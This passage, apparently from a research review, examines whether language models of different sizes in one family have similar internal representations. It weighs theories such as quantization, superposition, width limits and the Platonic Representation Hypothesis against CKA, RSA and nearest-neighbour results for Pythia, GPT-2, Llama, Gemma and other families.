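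*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* describes the idea that everything a model learns is discrete as its riskiest assumption. On most tokens, Pythia's loss fell at several model sizes rather than at just one. This fits the quantization model if most tokens rely on many skills, but it also fits a gradual process with no discrete skills. Skills may also build on one another, in which case frequency alone wouldn't determine the order in which models learn them. In the artificial task, the random initial weights may have influenced which subtasks a network learned, so a small network's skills need not be an exact subset of a large one's. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the quantization model predicts well how loss falls with parameters but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps.

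Nesting could also be hard to see in sparse dictionaries, because a larger dictionary may use its extra entries to subdivide one common, multi-dimensional feature instead of finding rarer ones. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) found that larger dictionaries can do this in simulations.

### The same features with less interference

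A small model might instead have all the features of a large one, but with more overlap between them. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied how the cost of superposition changes with width. Their toy model compresses many features into d dimensions and then tries to recover them:

h = Wᵀx,  y = ReLU(Wh + b).

Here x holds the strength of each feature, each row of W is one feature's direction, h is the compressed representation and y is the reconstruction. Some features occur much more often than others. Adjusting weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, could move the model between two regimes.

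With strong weight decay, the model kept roughly the d most frequent features and dropped the rest. Its loss was then the total frequency of the dropped features, much as in the quantization model. When the team reversed the decay so that it kept each feature's vector near length 1, the model represented all the features, and its loss came from their overlaps. Geometry limits how small these can be. Among ν vectors of length 1 in d dimensions, the largest overlap (the inner product of two vectors, ignoring sign) is at least

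κ = √((ν − d) / (d(ν − 1))),

which is close to 1/√d when there are many more vectors than dimensions. That is about 0.044 at Pythia-70M's width of 512 and 0.014 at Pythia-12B's width of 5,120. Squared overlaps therefore fall roughly as 1/d, and in the toy model the loss did too, for a wide range of feature frequencies.

Liu, Liu and Gore checked this on OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia models by treating each token in the vocabulary as a feature and its row in the output matrix as the feature's direction. The mean squared overlap between directions again fell roughly as 1/d, and the part of the loss that depends on model size fell as d^−0.91. They concluded that real language models represent all their features, in directions that overlap.

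Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, write the inner product of two inputs' representations as a sum of three parts: one from the attributes that the inputs share, one from overlaps between features, and noise. The inputs share the same attributes whichever model represents them, while the overlaps vary between models. As width grows, the overlaps shrink, so the inner products in different models move closer to the part from shared attributes and therefore to each other. Across 30 models, they found that features in sparse dictionaries overlapped less at greater widths.

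On this account, similarity should rise with width even if larger models have no new features. Neighbourhoods should also agree better between models than overall geometry does. Two models can give the same attribute different weights, which changes CKA, but inputs that share many attributes will still be close together in both.

However, the check on real language models covers only the output matrix. Tokens aren't the only features, and the middle layers, where most comparisons take place, may arrange features differently. The toy model also has no stack of layers, so it predicts nothing about depth.

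A sparse dictionary may not distinguish this account from the quantization model. In the toy model, rarer features had shorter vectors and larger overlaps, so a dictionary trained on a narrow model could miss them and make them look absent. A more direct test is to train a linear classifier on the small model's activations to detect a rare feature found in the large model. The classifier should beat chance if the small model stores the feature faintly and fail if the model lacks it. Even without the feature, though, the classifier could succeed by relying on other features that tend to occur with it.

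### A common limit as width grows

Larger models might also resemble each other because random differences average out. Divided by the width d, each inner product that goes into CKA is an average over neurons:

K(x, x′) = (1/d) Σᵢ hᵢ(x)hᵢ(x′),

where hᵢ(x) is the activation of neuron i on input x. In some theories of very wide networks, each neuron behaves like an independent draw from a distribution that doesn't depend on the initial weights. The average then settles down as width grows, like the average of many dice rolls, and all sufficiently wide networks have the same K. Random deviations shrink as 1/√d, so the expected squared difference between models of widths d₁ and d₂ is proportional to 1/d₁ + 1/d₂. By this formula, the difference between Pythia-70M and 160M is about seven times that between the 6.9B and 12B models.

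Whether such a limit describes trained models depends on the parametrization, the rule for how initial weights and learning rates change with width. *Global Convergence and Rich Feature Learning in L-Layer Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2025) explains that under the standard parametrization, or the one used in neural tangent kernel (NTK) theory, the features of an infinitely wide network stay essentially the same as at random initialization. Such networks have similar representations only because none of them has learned any features. The maximal update parametrization (μP) rescales weights and learning rates so that features keep changing during training at any width.

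For *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023), Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues trained image classifiers and transformers of many widths with μP. As width grew, the classifiers' CKA with the widest network rose toward 1, and the transformers' attention matrices approached those of the widest transformer. These matrices record how much each token draws on each other token, so their dimensions depend on the length of the text and not on width. They are cleaner evidence than the CKA results because the width bias in CKA can't explain their agreement. The team didn't find this consistency under the NTK parametrization.

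The width needed to approximate the limit depends on the task and the length of training. On a simple image task, a width of 128 was enough. Transformers needed about 4,000 for one pass through WikiText-103, and narrower ones drifted away from the wide ones as training went on. In Pythia, only the 6.9B and 12B models are that wide, and they trained on about 3,000 times as much text. Averaging the predictions of many narrow networks gave worse results than one wide network, so narrow networks differ from the limit systematically as well as randomly. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (2025) cites later tests in which the μP limit tracked finite networks closely over long stretches of training, while networks in the NTK parametrization departed from their limit within a few steps.

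The theory's conditions don't hold for public model families. Neither Pythia nor OPT uses μP, and both change depth along with width. Vyas and colleagues also limit their claim to networks with equal training time, a condition that Pythia meets but Gemma 2 doesn't.

### Pressures toward one representation

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, make the broadest claim, that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some models learn from text and others from images. They propose three causes. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves less room for models to differ. A larger model can represent more functions, so it is more likely to get close to the best one. Networks also tend to find simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues expect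 this tendency to strengthen with size, which would stop large models from using their extra capacity in idiosyncratic ways.

They also derive what the shared representation could be. Imagine a model that learns to tell pairs of observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. At its optimum, the inner product of two observations' vectors equals, up to a constant, their pointwise mutual information,

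PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))],

which measures how much more often a and b occur together than they would by chance. If two words each appear in 1% of passages and appear together in 0.5%, their PMI is log 50, or about 3.9. If every event in the world corresponds to exactly one image and exactly one text, these probabilities are the same for images as for text. Both models then arrive at the same table of inner products, and their CKA is 1.

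Real images and captions contain different information, as Huh and colleagues acknowledge. This matters less for models in one family, which all read the same text. But language models learn to predict the next token, whereas the derivation assumes a model that learns to distinguish pairs that occur together from pairs that don't. The derivation also concerns all distances, while the trend that Huh and colleagues measured is mainly in mutual k-NN. Gröger and colleagues found that calibration largely removes the corresponding trend in CKA, though Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) showed in *From Plato to Aristotle* that this can happen because the calibration is applied to a maximum over layers.

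The argument about tasks has experimental support. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained small transformers on geometric questions about 5,075 cities, such as the distance between two of them, without giving the models the coordinates. Even among models with no task in common, average CKA rose as the number of tasks per model went from one to three, levelling off near 0.85 in most of the layers measured. Models trained on a single task also answered accurately, so better performance doesn't explain the rise. Within a model family, though, models of all sizes are trained on the same data. The argument applies there only if larger models master more of the tasks in that data, which makes it similar to the quantization model.

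The capacity argument assumes that models whose predictions are close to the best possible also have similar representations. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that this need not be true. They consider models that, like language models, score each output by the inner product of an input vector and an output vector. If two such models give exactly the same probabilities, then under mild conditions a linear map turns one's representations into the other's, but nearly equal probabilities don't guarantee this. In their construction, the second model has the same output vectors as the first but assigns them to different outputs, and its input vectors are changed to match. Lengthening all the output vectors makes both models give almost all the probability to the same answers, so their predictions become nearly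 identical even though no linear map relates their input vectors.

This construction relies on near-certainty, which text often doesn't allow, so it doesn't show that large language models actually diverge. In experiments with artificial data, wider networks had more similar representations. But the similarity must depend partly on which of the good solutions training reaches, and the capacity argument doesn't explain that.

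Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, solved a case in which training alone determines which optimal solution a network reaches. Their model is a stack of linear layers. Multiplying one layer by any invertible matrix and the next by its inverse leaves the output unchanged but distorts the representation between them, so almost all optimal solutions are misaligned. Stochastic gradient descent, which trains on random batches, is slightly biased towards solutions where the gradients are small. In this model, that bias makes the representations in every layer of every network match up to rotation and scale, whatever the networks' depths, as long as they are wide enough for the task. None of the three proposed causes is involved. If real training worked this way, similarity would be as high between small models as between large ones. Real networks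 aren't linear, and their similarity scores are far from perfect, but the result shows that convergence alone is not evidence for the three causes.

### Depth

None of the four accounts predicts which layers of two models should match when their depths differ. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways a model could use additional layers. If layers build increasingly abstract features out of simpler ones, a deeper model would repeat the early layers of a shallower one and add new layers after them. If layers instead divide one smooth path into smaller steps, or if they make similar, noisy corrections whose errors partly cancel, each layer should change the residual stream less in a deeper model.

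In Pythia-410M, the middle layers each turned the residual stream by a similar small angle for 99.6% of tokens. Across the Pythia models, the average angle in the middle layers was roughly proportional to 1/depth, while the first and last layers made large turns at every depth. This counts against the idea that a small model corresponds to the first layers of a large one. Successive updates pointed in largely unrelated directions, which fits layers making noisy corrections better than layers following a smooth path. If that is right, a middle layer of one model may match a broad band of layers in another rather than just one. But two models could turn the residual stream by equally small angles and still have quite different representations, so the angles alone can't show that their layers match.

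Ziyin and Chuang's linear model shows how much the answer can depend on training. With stochastic gradient descent and no weight decay, every layer matches every other. With weight decay and no randomness from batches, the representation at layer i of D is, in the simplest case they solve,

h_i = V^(i/D) Z^(1−i/D) x,

up to rotation, where V is the map the network has to learn and Z is a fixed transformation of the input x. Apart from the data, this depends only on i/D. Two networks of different depths trained on the same data would therefore match exactly at equal relative depth.

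### Where the predictions differ

All four accounts allow similarity to rise with size, so finding such a rise doesn't favour any of them. Comparing models of the same size trained from different seeds is more informative. Under a strict version of the quantization model, two such models have the same skills, whatever their size. If the differences between them come from interference or random deviations from a common limit, the squared difference should roughly halve from Pythia-70M to Pythia-410M because width doubles, though depth also increases.

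| Account | Are larger pairs more alike? | Do features recur across sizes? | How does a small model differ from a large one? | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | On running text, yes; in the share of common features, only if the models are closer in relative size | The small model's features recur in the large one, but many of the large model's don't recur in the small one | It has fewer features | The small model faintly represents the large model's rare features |
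| Superposition | Yes, as width grows, including between seeds | In both directions, with rare features faint in the small model | It has the same features with more interference | The large model's rare features are undetectable in the small one |
| Width limits | Yes, as width grows, if depth and training time are equal | In both directions, once both models are wide enough | It deviates from the common limit, both randomly and systematically | Wide seeds trained with μP differ as much as narrow ones |
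| Selective pressures | Yes, as performance improves, even across families | Mostly between large models; a small model may have features of its own | It is further from the shared representation | Small models agree with each other as closely as large ones do |

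## Similarity scores between sizes of one family

Few researchers have published similarity scores for individual pairs of sizes. Most studies include many families and report averages over all pairs of models, which hide any differences between sizes. Studies that compare models within families mostly find that two sizes of one family resemble each other more than models from different families do. Pythia-2.8B is the best-documented exception.

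### BERT and GPT-2

The oldest comparison, *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models* (Wu, Belinkov and colleagues, 2020), is now mainly of historical interest because its largest models have only 24 layers. It covers two sizes each of GPT-2, BERT and XLNet, and three versions of ELMo. BERT learns to fill in hidden words, XLNet predicts words in varying orders, and the original ELMo is a recurrent network, which reads a text one word at a time. The team ran every model on the same English sentences and computed CKA, among other scores, for all pairs of layers. The 12-layer and 24-layer versions of BERT had substantially similar representations, as did the two sizes of recurrent ELMo. Scores between families were lower, but still well above zero. Individual neurons rarely had close counterparts in another model, even where the CKA between whole layers was high.

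Models in one family usually learn from the same data, which could explain their similarity. Wu and colleagues therefore also compared GPT-2 and XLNet networks with random weights. Even these untrained networks resembled their own family more than the other, so architecture alone creates some similarity.

One likely reason is that an untrained transformer mostly passes its input along. Each token starts as a vector, and each layer adds something random to it, so two occurrences of "the" stay fairly close together whatever the weights are. Two untrained networks that split text in the same way will therefore group the same tokens together. Subtracting the untrained score from the trained one does not isolate what was learned, because training replaces most of the initial geometry: trained models bore little resemblance to untrained ones except in their bottom layers. An untrained pair is more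 useful as a reference point. Later comparisons of Pythia models do not include one.

The training objective also affected similarity. One version of ELMo used a transformer instead of a recurrent network but kept ELMo's objective. Its layers were more similar to those of the other ELMo models and GPT than to those of BERT or XLNet, even though BERT and XLNet are also transformers.

### Pythia from 1 to 6.9 billion parameters

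Brown and colleagues used CKA to compare features across a scaling family of language models, and knew of no earlier study that had done so. They recorded the residual stream after every layer of the Pythia models trained on the deduplicated Pile, then computed unbiased CKA for each pair of layers, one sequence of text at a time. They compared four sizes (1B, 1.4B, 2.8B and 6.9B) with one another, in six pairs. They published the scores as heat maps, with one model's layers along each axis, and gave no numerical values for the pairs.

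Early layers were very similar across sizes. Brown and colleagues suggest that in every model these layers turn the tokenizer's pieces into more useful units, for example by treating "birthday party" as a compound. A simpler explanation is that early layers still mostly represent the tokens themselves, which are the same for both models. Wu and Khosla (2026) found evidence for this in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, a study of 16 models from several families. They gave one model in a pair normal sentences and the other the same sentences with the words in random order. In the first layer, the representations matched nearly as well as when both models read the normal sentences. In the second-to-last layer, scrambling lowered RSA from 0.47 to 0.22.

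Within Pythia-6.9B, the layers formed three blocks, with layers more similar within a block than across blocks: the first three layers, the last layer, and everything in between. The same pattern appeared between models, and the middle layers of the 1B and 1.4B models closely resembled those of the 6.9B model. Because the similarity extends over a whole block, it doesn't show which individual layers correspond.

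The similarity score may also be a poor measure of how similarly the models represent most words, because one component holds nearly all the variance in the middle layers of Pythia-1.4B and 6.9B. Brown and colleagues did not repeat the comparison without that component.

Computing the scores one sequence at a time also limits the result, because centering removes whatever all the tokens in a sequence share, such as the topic of a long document. The scores therefore compare how two models distinguish tokens within a sequence, and reflect much less of how they distinguish one document from another.

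The study's published comparisons between sizes run only from 1B to 6.9B, a factor of about 8 in non-embedding parameters, while the Pythia family spans a factor of about 600. The 70M, 160M and 410M models appear only in plots that compare the layers of one model with each other. These plots don't support the claim in the introduction that early layers are highly similar from 70M to 1B, if it is read as a claim about different sizes, because two models can each have very uniform layers without being similar to each other.

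### The Pythia-2.8B anomaly

The 2.8B model didn't fit the pattern. Its middle layers had low CKA with those of the other three models, and its early block had two layers instead of three. Three of the six pairs include this model, so only the other three pairs are evidence that the middle layers agree.

Brown and colleagues suggest that the size of Pythia-2.8B's attention heads might be the cause. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head separately computes how much to draw on every earlier token. The heads have 80 dimensions in Pythia-2.8B, compared with 128 in the 1.4B and 6.9B models and 256 in the 1B model. Pythia models use a quarter of each head's dimensions to encode token positions, so the 2.8B model also has fewer dimensions for this.

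This explanation remains untested. The 70M, 160M and 410M models have even smaller heads, with 64 dimensions, but they appear only in within-model plots. If small heads cause the mismatch, Pythia-410M should also have low CKA with the 1.4B model, which has the same number of layers. A difference in head size alone can't be enough, because the 1B model's heads are twice as large as the 6.9B model's, and the middle layers of these two models still match. The 2.8B model's heads are closer in size to the 6.9B model's, smaller by a factor of only 1.6.

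A second team, Jalouzot, Pallier and colleagues (2024), found the same anomaly with a different method. In *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?*, they measured which grammatical properties of a sentence determine its position in a model's representation. They excluded the deduplicated Pythia-2.8B from the 2026 revision because the model's results were degenerate and inconsistent with those of neighbouring sizes. They suspect a corrupted checkpoint or a failed training run. The table lists their results for each Pythia model with its head size and the CKA findings.

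| Pythia model | Head size | Middle-layer CKA with other sizes | Grammatical analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 64 | Not compared | Excluded: poor fit |
| 160M | 64 | Not compared | Excluded: poor fit |
| 410M | 64 | Not compared | Included |
| 1B | 256 | High, except with 2.8B | Included |
| 1.4B | 128 | High, except with 2.8B | Included |
| 2.8B | 80 | Low with all three | Excluded: degenerate |
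| 6.9B | 128 | High, except with 2.8B | Included |
| 12B | 128 | Not compared | Included |

Small heads, the first explanation, are unlikely on their own to have caused the anomaly, at least in the grammatical analysis. Three of the four models with small heads failed that analysis, but Jalouzot and colleagues attribute the poor fit of the two smallest models to their size, and the fourth, Pythia-410M, caused no such problem. OPT-2.7B is a better comparison because it has the same number of layers, width and head size as Pythia-2.8B, and the team kept it in the analysis.

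A failed training run isn't an obvious explanation either. Pythia's benchmark results improve steadily with size, and the 2.8B model's LAMBADA score falls between those of its neighbours, whereas a badly damaged model should do worse. A third possibility is that the 2.8B model's largest activations occur on different tokens than in the other models. Its CKA with them would then be low even if it represented ordinary words in much the same way.

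These explanations would be fairly easy to tell apart. Biderman and colleagues also trained a 2.8B model on the original Pile, with the same head size but different weights. If that model is an outlier too, the design is probably the cause. If it isn't, the problem is in the one run or its saved weights. Removing the first principal component before computing CKA would test the third explanation, and Pythia's intermediate checkpoints could show when the mismatch began.

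### Linguistic signatures in GPT-2, OPT and Pythia

We can't tell from a high CKA which properties of a text two models represent alike. To study this, Jalouzot and colleagues used about 7,700 artificial sentences that vary in 12 known features. Two are grammatical: the type of relative clause ("who sees the girl" or "who the girl sees") and whether the clause comes in the middle or at the end of the sentence. The others are the number, gender and frequency of each of three nouns, and the verb.

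For each layer, the team took the activations at the full stop, where a model has processed the whole sentence, and measured the distance between every two sentences. They then tried to predict these distances from the features. If d_ij lists how sentences i and j differ in each feature, the predicted distance is

D̂_ij = √(d_ijᵀ W d_ij),

where W is a table of weights for the features and their combinations. Training adjusts W until the predicted distances have nearly the same order as the actual ones. To find out how important a feature is, the researchers shuffle its values among pairs of held-out sentences and measure how far the rank correlation between predicted and actual distances falls. The list of importances is the layer's linguistic signature.

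Suppose sentences with different types of relative clause lie far apart in some layer, while noun gender makes little difference. That layer's signature then has a high value for clause type and low values for gender. A second model could have the same signature even if its activations had a different width and pointed in different directions.

A model's signatures form a path from its first layer to its last. Models from one family followed very similar paths, with the same features gaining and losing importance in the same order and by similar amounts. In many models, clause type and position mattered most in the middle layers. To compare models of different depths, the team stretched one model's sequence of layers to fit the other's as closely as possible, so two models can match well even if the same features emerge at different depths.

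Similar paths are weaker evidence than they may seem, particularly in the first and last layers. The correlation between predicted and actual distances peaked at 0.5 to 0.7 in the middle layers but was only about 0.2 in the first and last, where most of the geometry depends on something other than the 12 features. However, the team also computed RSA directly from the activations of GPT-2, OPT and Pythia, and models of one family again followed similar paths. The resemblance is therefore not just a product of the chosen features.

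The OPT models in the study, which range from 125 million to 13 billion parameters, follow the general pattern, but their results appear only in plots. The team left out OPT-350M because the width of its final layer drops from 1,024 to 512.

Across all 43 models in the 2026 revision, release date and family were the best predictors of how similar two models' signatures were. Parameter count, amount of training data and depth contributed less. Models in a family are usually released at about the same time, so release date and family both separate families much more than they separate sizes within a family.

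Excluding the 14M, 70M and 160M Pythia models probably makes size look less important than it is, because these are the models in which size seems to make the greatest difference to how a sentence is represented. The team dropped them because the method couldn't reliably detect the two grammatical contrasts in them. The smallest GPT-2 and OPT models stayed in the study although they have fewer parameters than Pythia-160M, so a small parameter count can't fully explain the exclusions.

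### Llama, Qwen, Gemma and OLMo

Studies of newer families report only a few scores for specific sizes. The clearest comes from *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026), which studies how models represent 21 emotional categories, such as "hopeful", "guilty" and "neutral". Jeong gave each model short passages about people in these states, averaged the activations for each emotion, and subtracted the overall mean to get 21 vectors per model. Jeong then calculated the cosine similarity between each pair of a model's vectors, and compared two models by the rank correlation between their lists of 210 similarities.

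The instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B had a correlation of 0.919, the highest among ten pairs of models from Qwen, SmolLM2, Llama and Mistral. The other nine pairs all came from different families and averaged about 0.82. By this measure, the two Llama sizes were as similar as Llama 3.2 3B before and after instruction tuning, which correlated at 0.918. Jeong chose the layer in each model where its representations of emotions were most distinct, without looking at the other model, so the result is not inflated by a search for the best-matching layers.

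This score comes from a single pair of models, and the two aren't independent. They belong to successive generations of Llama, and Meta made the 3B model by pruning the 8B model and training it further to match the predictions of larger Llama models. Two sizes trained separately could be less alike. The score also depends on how researchers obtain the emotion vectors. For Llama 3.1 8B, the vectors that Jeong derived from text the model generated correlated at only 0.355 with those derived from passages given to it as input.

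Two sizes of one family can score lower on similarity than models from different families. In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) studied whether similar models cooperate better in games. They computed CKA for 276 pairings of 23 instruction-tuned models, including each model paired with itself. The models include Qwen2.5 from 3B to 72B, Gemma 3 from 1B to 27B, and OLMo 2 at 1B and 13B. Pairs from the same family tended to be more similar, but Gemma 3 4B and 12B had the lowest score of all the pairings.

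That score was 0.106, averaged over every combination of layers on 1,000 passages from WikiText. Averaging this way lowers the score because it includes comparisons between the first layers of one model and the last layers of the other. Even a model compared with itself scores below 1, and the highest score in the study was 0.92, for Phi-4 and itself. When Potter and colleagues matched each layer with its best counterpart, the Gemma pair's score rose to 0.288 but was still the lowest.

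The low score comes from ordinary CKA, which has a high baseline for wide models. Both Gemma models are more than 2,000 dimensions wide, so independent noise in all dimensions would score above 0.6 with 1,000 inputs. By the same formula, a score near 0.1 suggests that typical layers have only about 120 effective dimensions, or fewer. The score would then depend on whether a few dominant directions match, and these could differ even if the two models represent most of the text similarly. Unbiased CKA without the largest components would be a fairer test.

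The smallest Gemma 3 model was an outlier in the emotion study as well. Before instruction tuning, its emotion vectors correlated at only about 0.2 with those of every other model, and at 0.19 with those of its own instruction-tuned version. Its activations for unrelated sentences pointed in almost the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.997, and became numerically unstable in the deeper layers. Jeong regards scores for such a model as unreliable. Including it in a plot of similarity against size could create a rising trend by itself.

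Other recent studies include several sizes of one family but report only scores averaged over all pairs of models. Wu and Khosla tested two sizes each of GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5. *Convergence Without Understanding* gives mean CKA over 91 pairs of models, including four sizes of Qwen2.5. These four would be a useful test of whether size or performance matters more, because their accuracy on the study's problems doesn't rise with size. The 1.5B model solved 55.0% of the problems and the 14B model 51.0%.

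A single RSA score over all sentences can hide disagreement about which sentences are most similar. In their pooled results for 10,000 web sentences, Wu and Khosla found an average RSA of about 0.53 over all pairs. When they compared only the closest neighbours, with each neighbourhood covering 0.5% of the sentences, the correlation was only about 0.10. Two models can thus separate cooking from politics in the same way and still disagree about which of two recipes is closer to a third. Part of the drop may be statistical, since distances between close neighbours vary less and noise affects their order more. Two sizes of one family may agree better on such details than the models in this mixed set, but the overall score wouldn't show it.

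### One run per size

Developers usually release one training run per size, so in all these comparisons a researcher can't tell whether an unusual result, such as the Pythia-2.8B anomaly, comes from the model's size or from that training run. Comparing two models on more text makes their similarity score more precise, but it doesn't show how much the score would differ with another run.

A high score is also hard to interpret, because it could come from the design, tokenizer and training data that two sizes share. The comparison of untrained networks shows that shared design can matter, and there are hints that shared data does too. When Jalouzot and colleagues searched other families for the closest match to layer 14 of Pythia-6.9B, they found it in Mamba-790M, which isn't a transformer and has about a ninth of the parameters. Qwen3-4B, a transformer closer in size, was the worst match.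 Mamba and Pythia use the same tokenizer and were both trained on the Pile. This is only one example, which the researchers selected as an illustration, but it suggests that sharing training data and a tokenizer can make models similar even when their designs differ.

A study would need several runs at each size to separate the effect of size from the variation between runs. Suppose Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B had a CKA of 0.70. If two runs of the 410M model also scored 0.70 with each other, the change in size would have added no measurable difference. If those two runs scored 0.95, most of the difference between the 410M and 1.4B models would come from the change in size and what accompanies it, such as a different learning rate and better predictions.

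## Whether larger models resemble each other more than smaller ones do

Testing whether larger models resemble each other more than smaller ones do requires at least four models, two large and two small. The result supports the claim if the large pair is more alike. The pairs should differ as little as possible in anything but size, so the best test compares models of the same size trained from different seeds, first at a small size and then at a large one. If each size has only one run, the next best choice is to compare two pairs with similar size ratios, such as Pythia's 160M and 1.0B models against its 1.4B and 12B models.

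Much of the published evidence comes from comparing models of various sizes with a fixed reference, such as a model trained on images, rather than with each other. Two models can both move closer to the reference without becoming much more alike. CKA is a cosine, so if two models each score c against the reference, their score with each other must be at least 2c² − 1. This minimum is 0.62 for c = 0.9, but for c = 0.7 it is negative and so guarantees no similarity. For mutual k-NN, where c is the fraction of neighbours each model shares with the reference, the minimum overlap is 2c − 1, which is above zero only when c is more than half.

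### Image classifiers and the first trends

The claim that larger models resemble each other more began with image classifiers. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on Representational Similarity in Neural Networks with Canonical Correlation*, trained convolutional networks of different widths on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with several seeds at each width. Comparing networks of equal width with a relative of SVCCA, they found that wide networks were more alike than narrow ones. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, found the same with CKA. Both studies rightly compared networks that differed only in their seed. But neither used null calibration, which came later, and sorting photographs into ten categories is a much simpler task than predicting text.

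Huh and colleagues grouped 78 image models with various architectures, training objectives and datasets by competence rather than size, using their average performance on a benchmark of visual tasks. The researchers then measured mutual k-NN between the models within each group, using photographs of places. The most competent models formed a tight cluster, while the weak ones differed more from each other. The study didn't hold design constant, so the strongest models may also have more similar training data and methods than the weakest, which could make them more alike whatever their size.

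Their better-known result comes from comparing language models with image models. They gave a language model captions from Wikipedia, gave an image model the matching pictures, and measured how much each item's nearest neighbours in one model overlapped with those in the other. The overlap rose roughly linearly with the language model's ability to predict web text. It was highest for CLIP, a type of image model trained on pictures paired with text, and fell after further training on image classification alone. The overlap therefore depends on training data as well as competence.

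The trend depended on the similarity score from the start. Bangachev and colleagues point out that Huh and colleagues reported only a very weak trend with CKA, even between models of the same modality, such as two image models.

### What is left after calibration

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison of language and image models with null calibration, which rescales each score using the score that unrelated representations would get. They paired 12 language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families with 17 image models from five families, for 204 pairs. Each pair processed 1,024 captions and pictures, and they reported the best match over all pairs of layers. The widest representations had eight times as many dimensions as inputs, so the baseline that width adds to ordinary CKA could have been large.

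For each score, the team computed the correlation between a language model's capability rank and its similarity to the image models:

| Score | Correlation with capability before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Mutual k-NN, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual k-NN, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Gröger and colleagues conclude that more capable models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on overall geometry. The result for neighbours held for two other neighbourhood scores and for several neighbourhood sizes. The trend was clearest for the ten nearest neighbours. With 100 neighbours, even the uncalibrated scores levelled off among the larger models.

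The result for overall geometry is less certain. Its correlation of 0.45 is positive, though weaker than 0.86, but the 204 pairs contain only 12 different language models. With 12 independent observations, a correlation of 0.45 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.17 to 0.81. The choice of image models matters too. The team computed the RV coefficient, which is identical to linear CKA on centered data, with only four of the image models. Its correlation with capability fell from 0.92 to 0.31.

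Unbiased CKA has almost no width baseline, so width can't explain why its correlation fell from 0.65 to nothing. The likely cause is the search for the best pair of layers, which may have inflated the original trend. However, Shi and colleagues' objection to calibrating a maximum over layers applies here too.

These correlations measure how consistently similarity rises with capability, not how much it rises. They all come from pairing a language model with an image model. They show that better language models arrange captions more like image models arrange the matching pictures, but not that larger language models are more similar to each other, for example that Pythia-6.9B and 12B are more alike than Pythia-70M and 160M.

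The same team's experiment with video models suggests that the weaker model in a pair can limit how similar the two are. They compared the same language models with four sizes of VideoMAE, a model trained on video. With the two larger sizes, mutual k-NN rose with the language model's capability, but with the two smaller sizes it stayed low regardless of that capability. If this also holds between language models, a pair with one small model should score low even if the other is very large.

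Gröger and colleagues compared model sizes within a family, but only for image models. They gave the same 1,024 images to pairs of models from the DINOv2 family and pairs from the AugReg family. The calibration threshold, the score that chance alone could produce, rose with the combined width of the two models, with a correlation of 0.88. This confirms that width inflates CKA in real networks as well as in simulations. However, the analysis covers the size of the correction, not whether the larger pairs were still more alike after it.

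### Neighbours, distances and learned maps

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that mutual k-NN and CKA differ in two ways. Mutual k-NN covers only close neighbours and ignores how far away they are, whereas CKA covers all pairs of inputs and depends on exact inner products. The trend in CKA could therefore have weakened either because models don't converge on how distant inputs relate to each other or because they don't converge on exact distances.

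To find out which, You and colleagues built a score that covers the whole set of inputs but ignores distances. For each model, they connected all 1,024 inputs using the 1,023 links with the smallest total length (a minimum spanning tree). The score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. On the same 204 pairs, this score also generally rose with capability after calibration, and its rank correlation with mutual k-NN was 0.968. They conclude that models converge on global structure as well as on neighbourhoods.

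This probably overstates how global the score is. A minimum spanning tree links every input to its nearest neighbour, so at least half of its links join nearest neighbours. One would therefore expect a strong correlation with mutual k-NN. A more demanding test would count only the links that join separate clusters.

The second half of the study is more convincing. The team kept the links that two models shared, but reduced the weight of each link if the models disagreed about its length. If D_X and D_Y are the lengths in the two models, each divided by a typical large distance in that model, the weight is

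w = exp(−|log D_X − log D_Y| / τ).

A smaller τ requires closer agreement. The table gives the weight of a link whose length differs by 10% between the models, and the average share of the calibrated score that remained.

| τ | Weight of a link that differs by 10% | Score remaining, nearest neighbours | Score remaining, spanning tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| No distance requirement | 1 | 100% | 100% |
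| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The loss was nearly the same for both scores, so exact distances matter more here than their range. The neighbour results at τ = 1 and τ = 0.1 are roughly what we would expect if the shared distances typically differed by 10 to 17%, which is not a large disagreement.

The trend with capability also flattened as τ fell. Some flattening is inevitable, because scores that are all close to zero can't differ much. But the rank correlation between size and score within each family also weakened, and rank correlation doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. Better models therefore share more neighbours, but there is less evidence that their distances to those neighbours match more closely.

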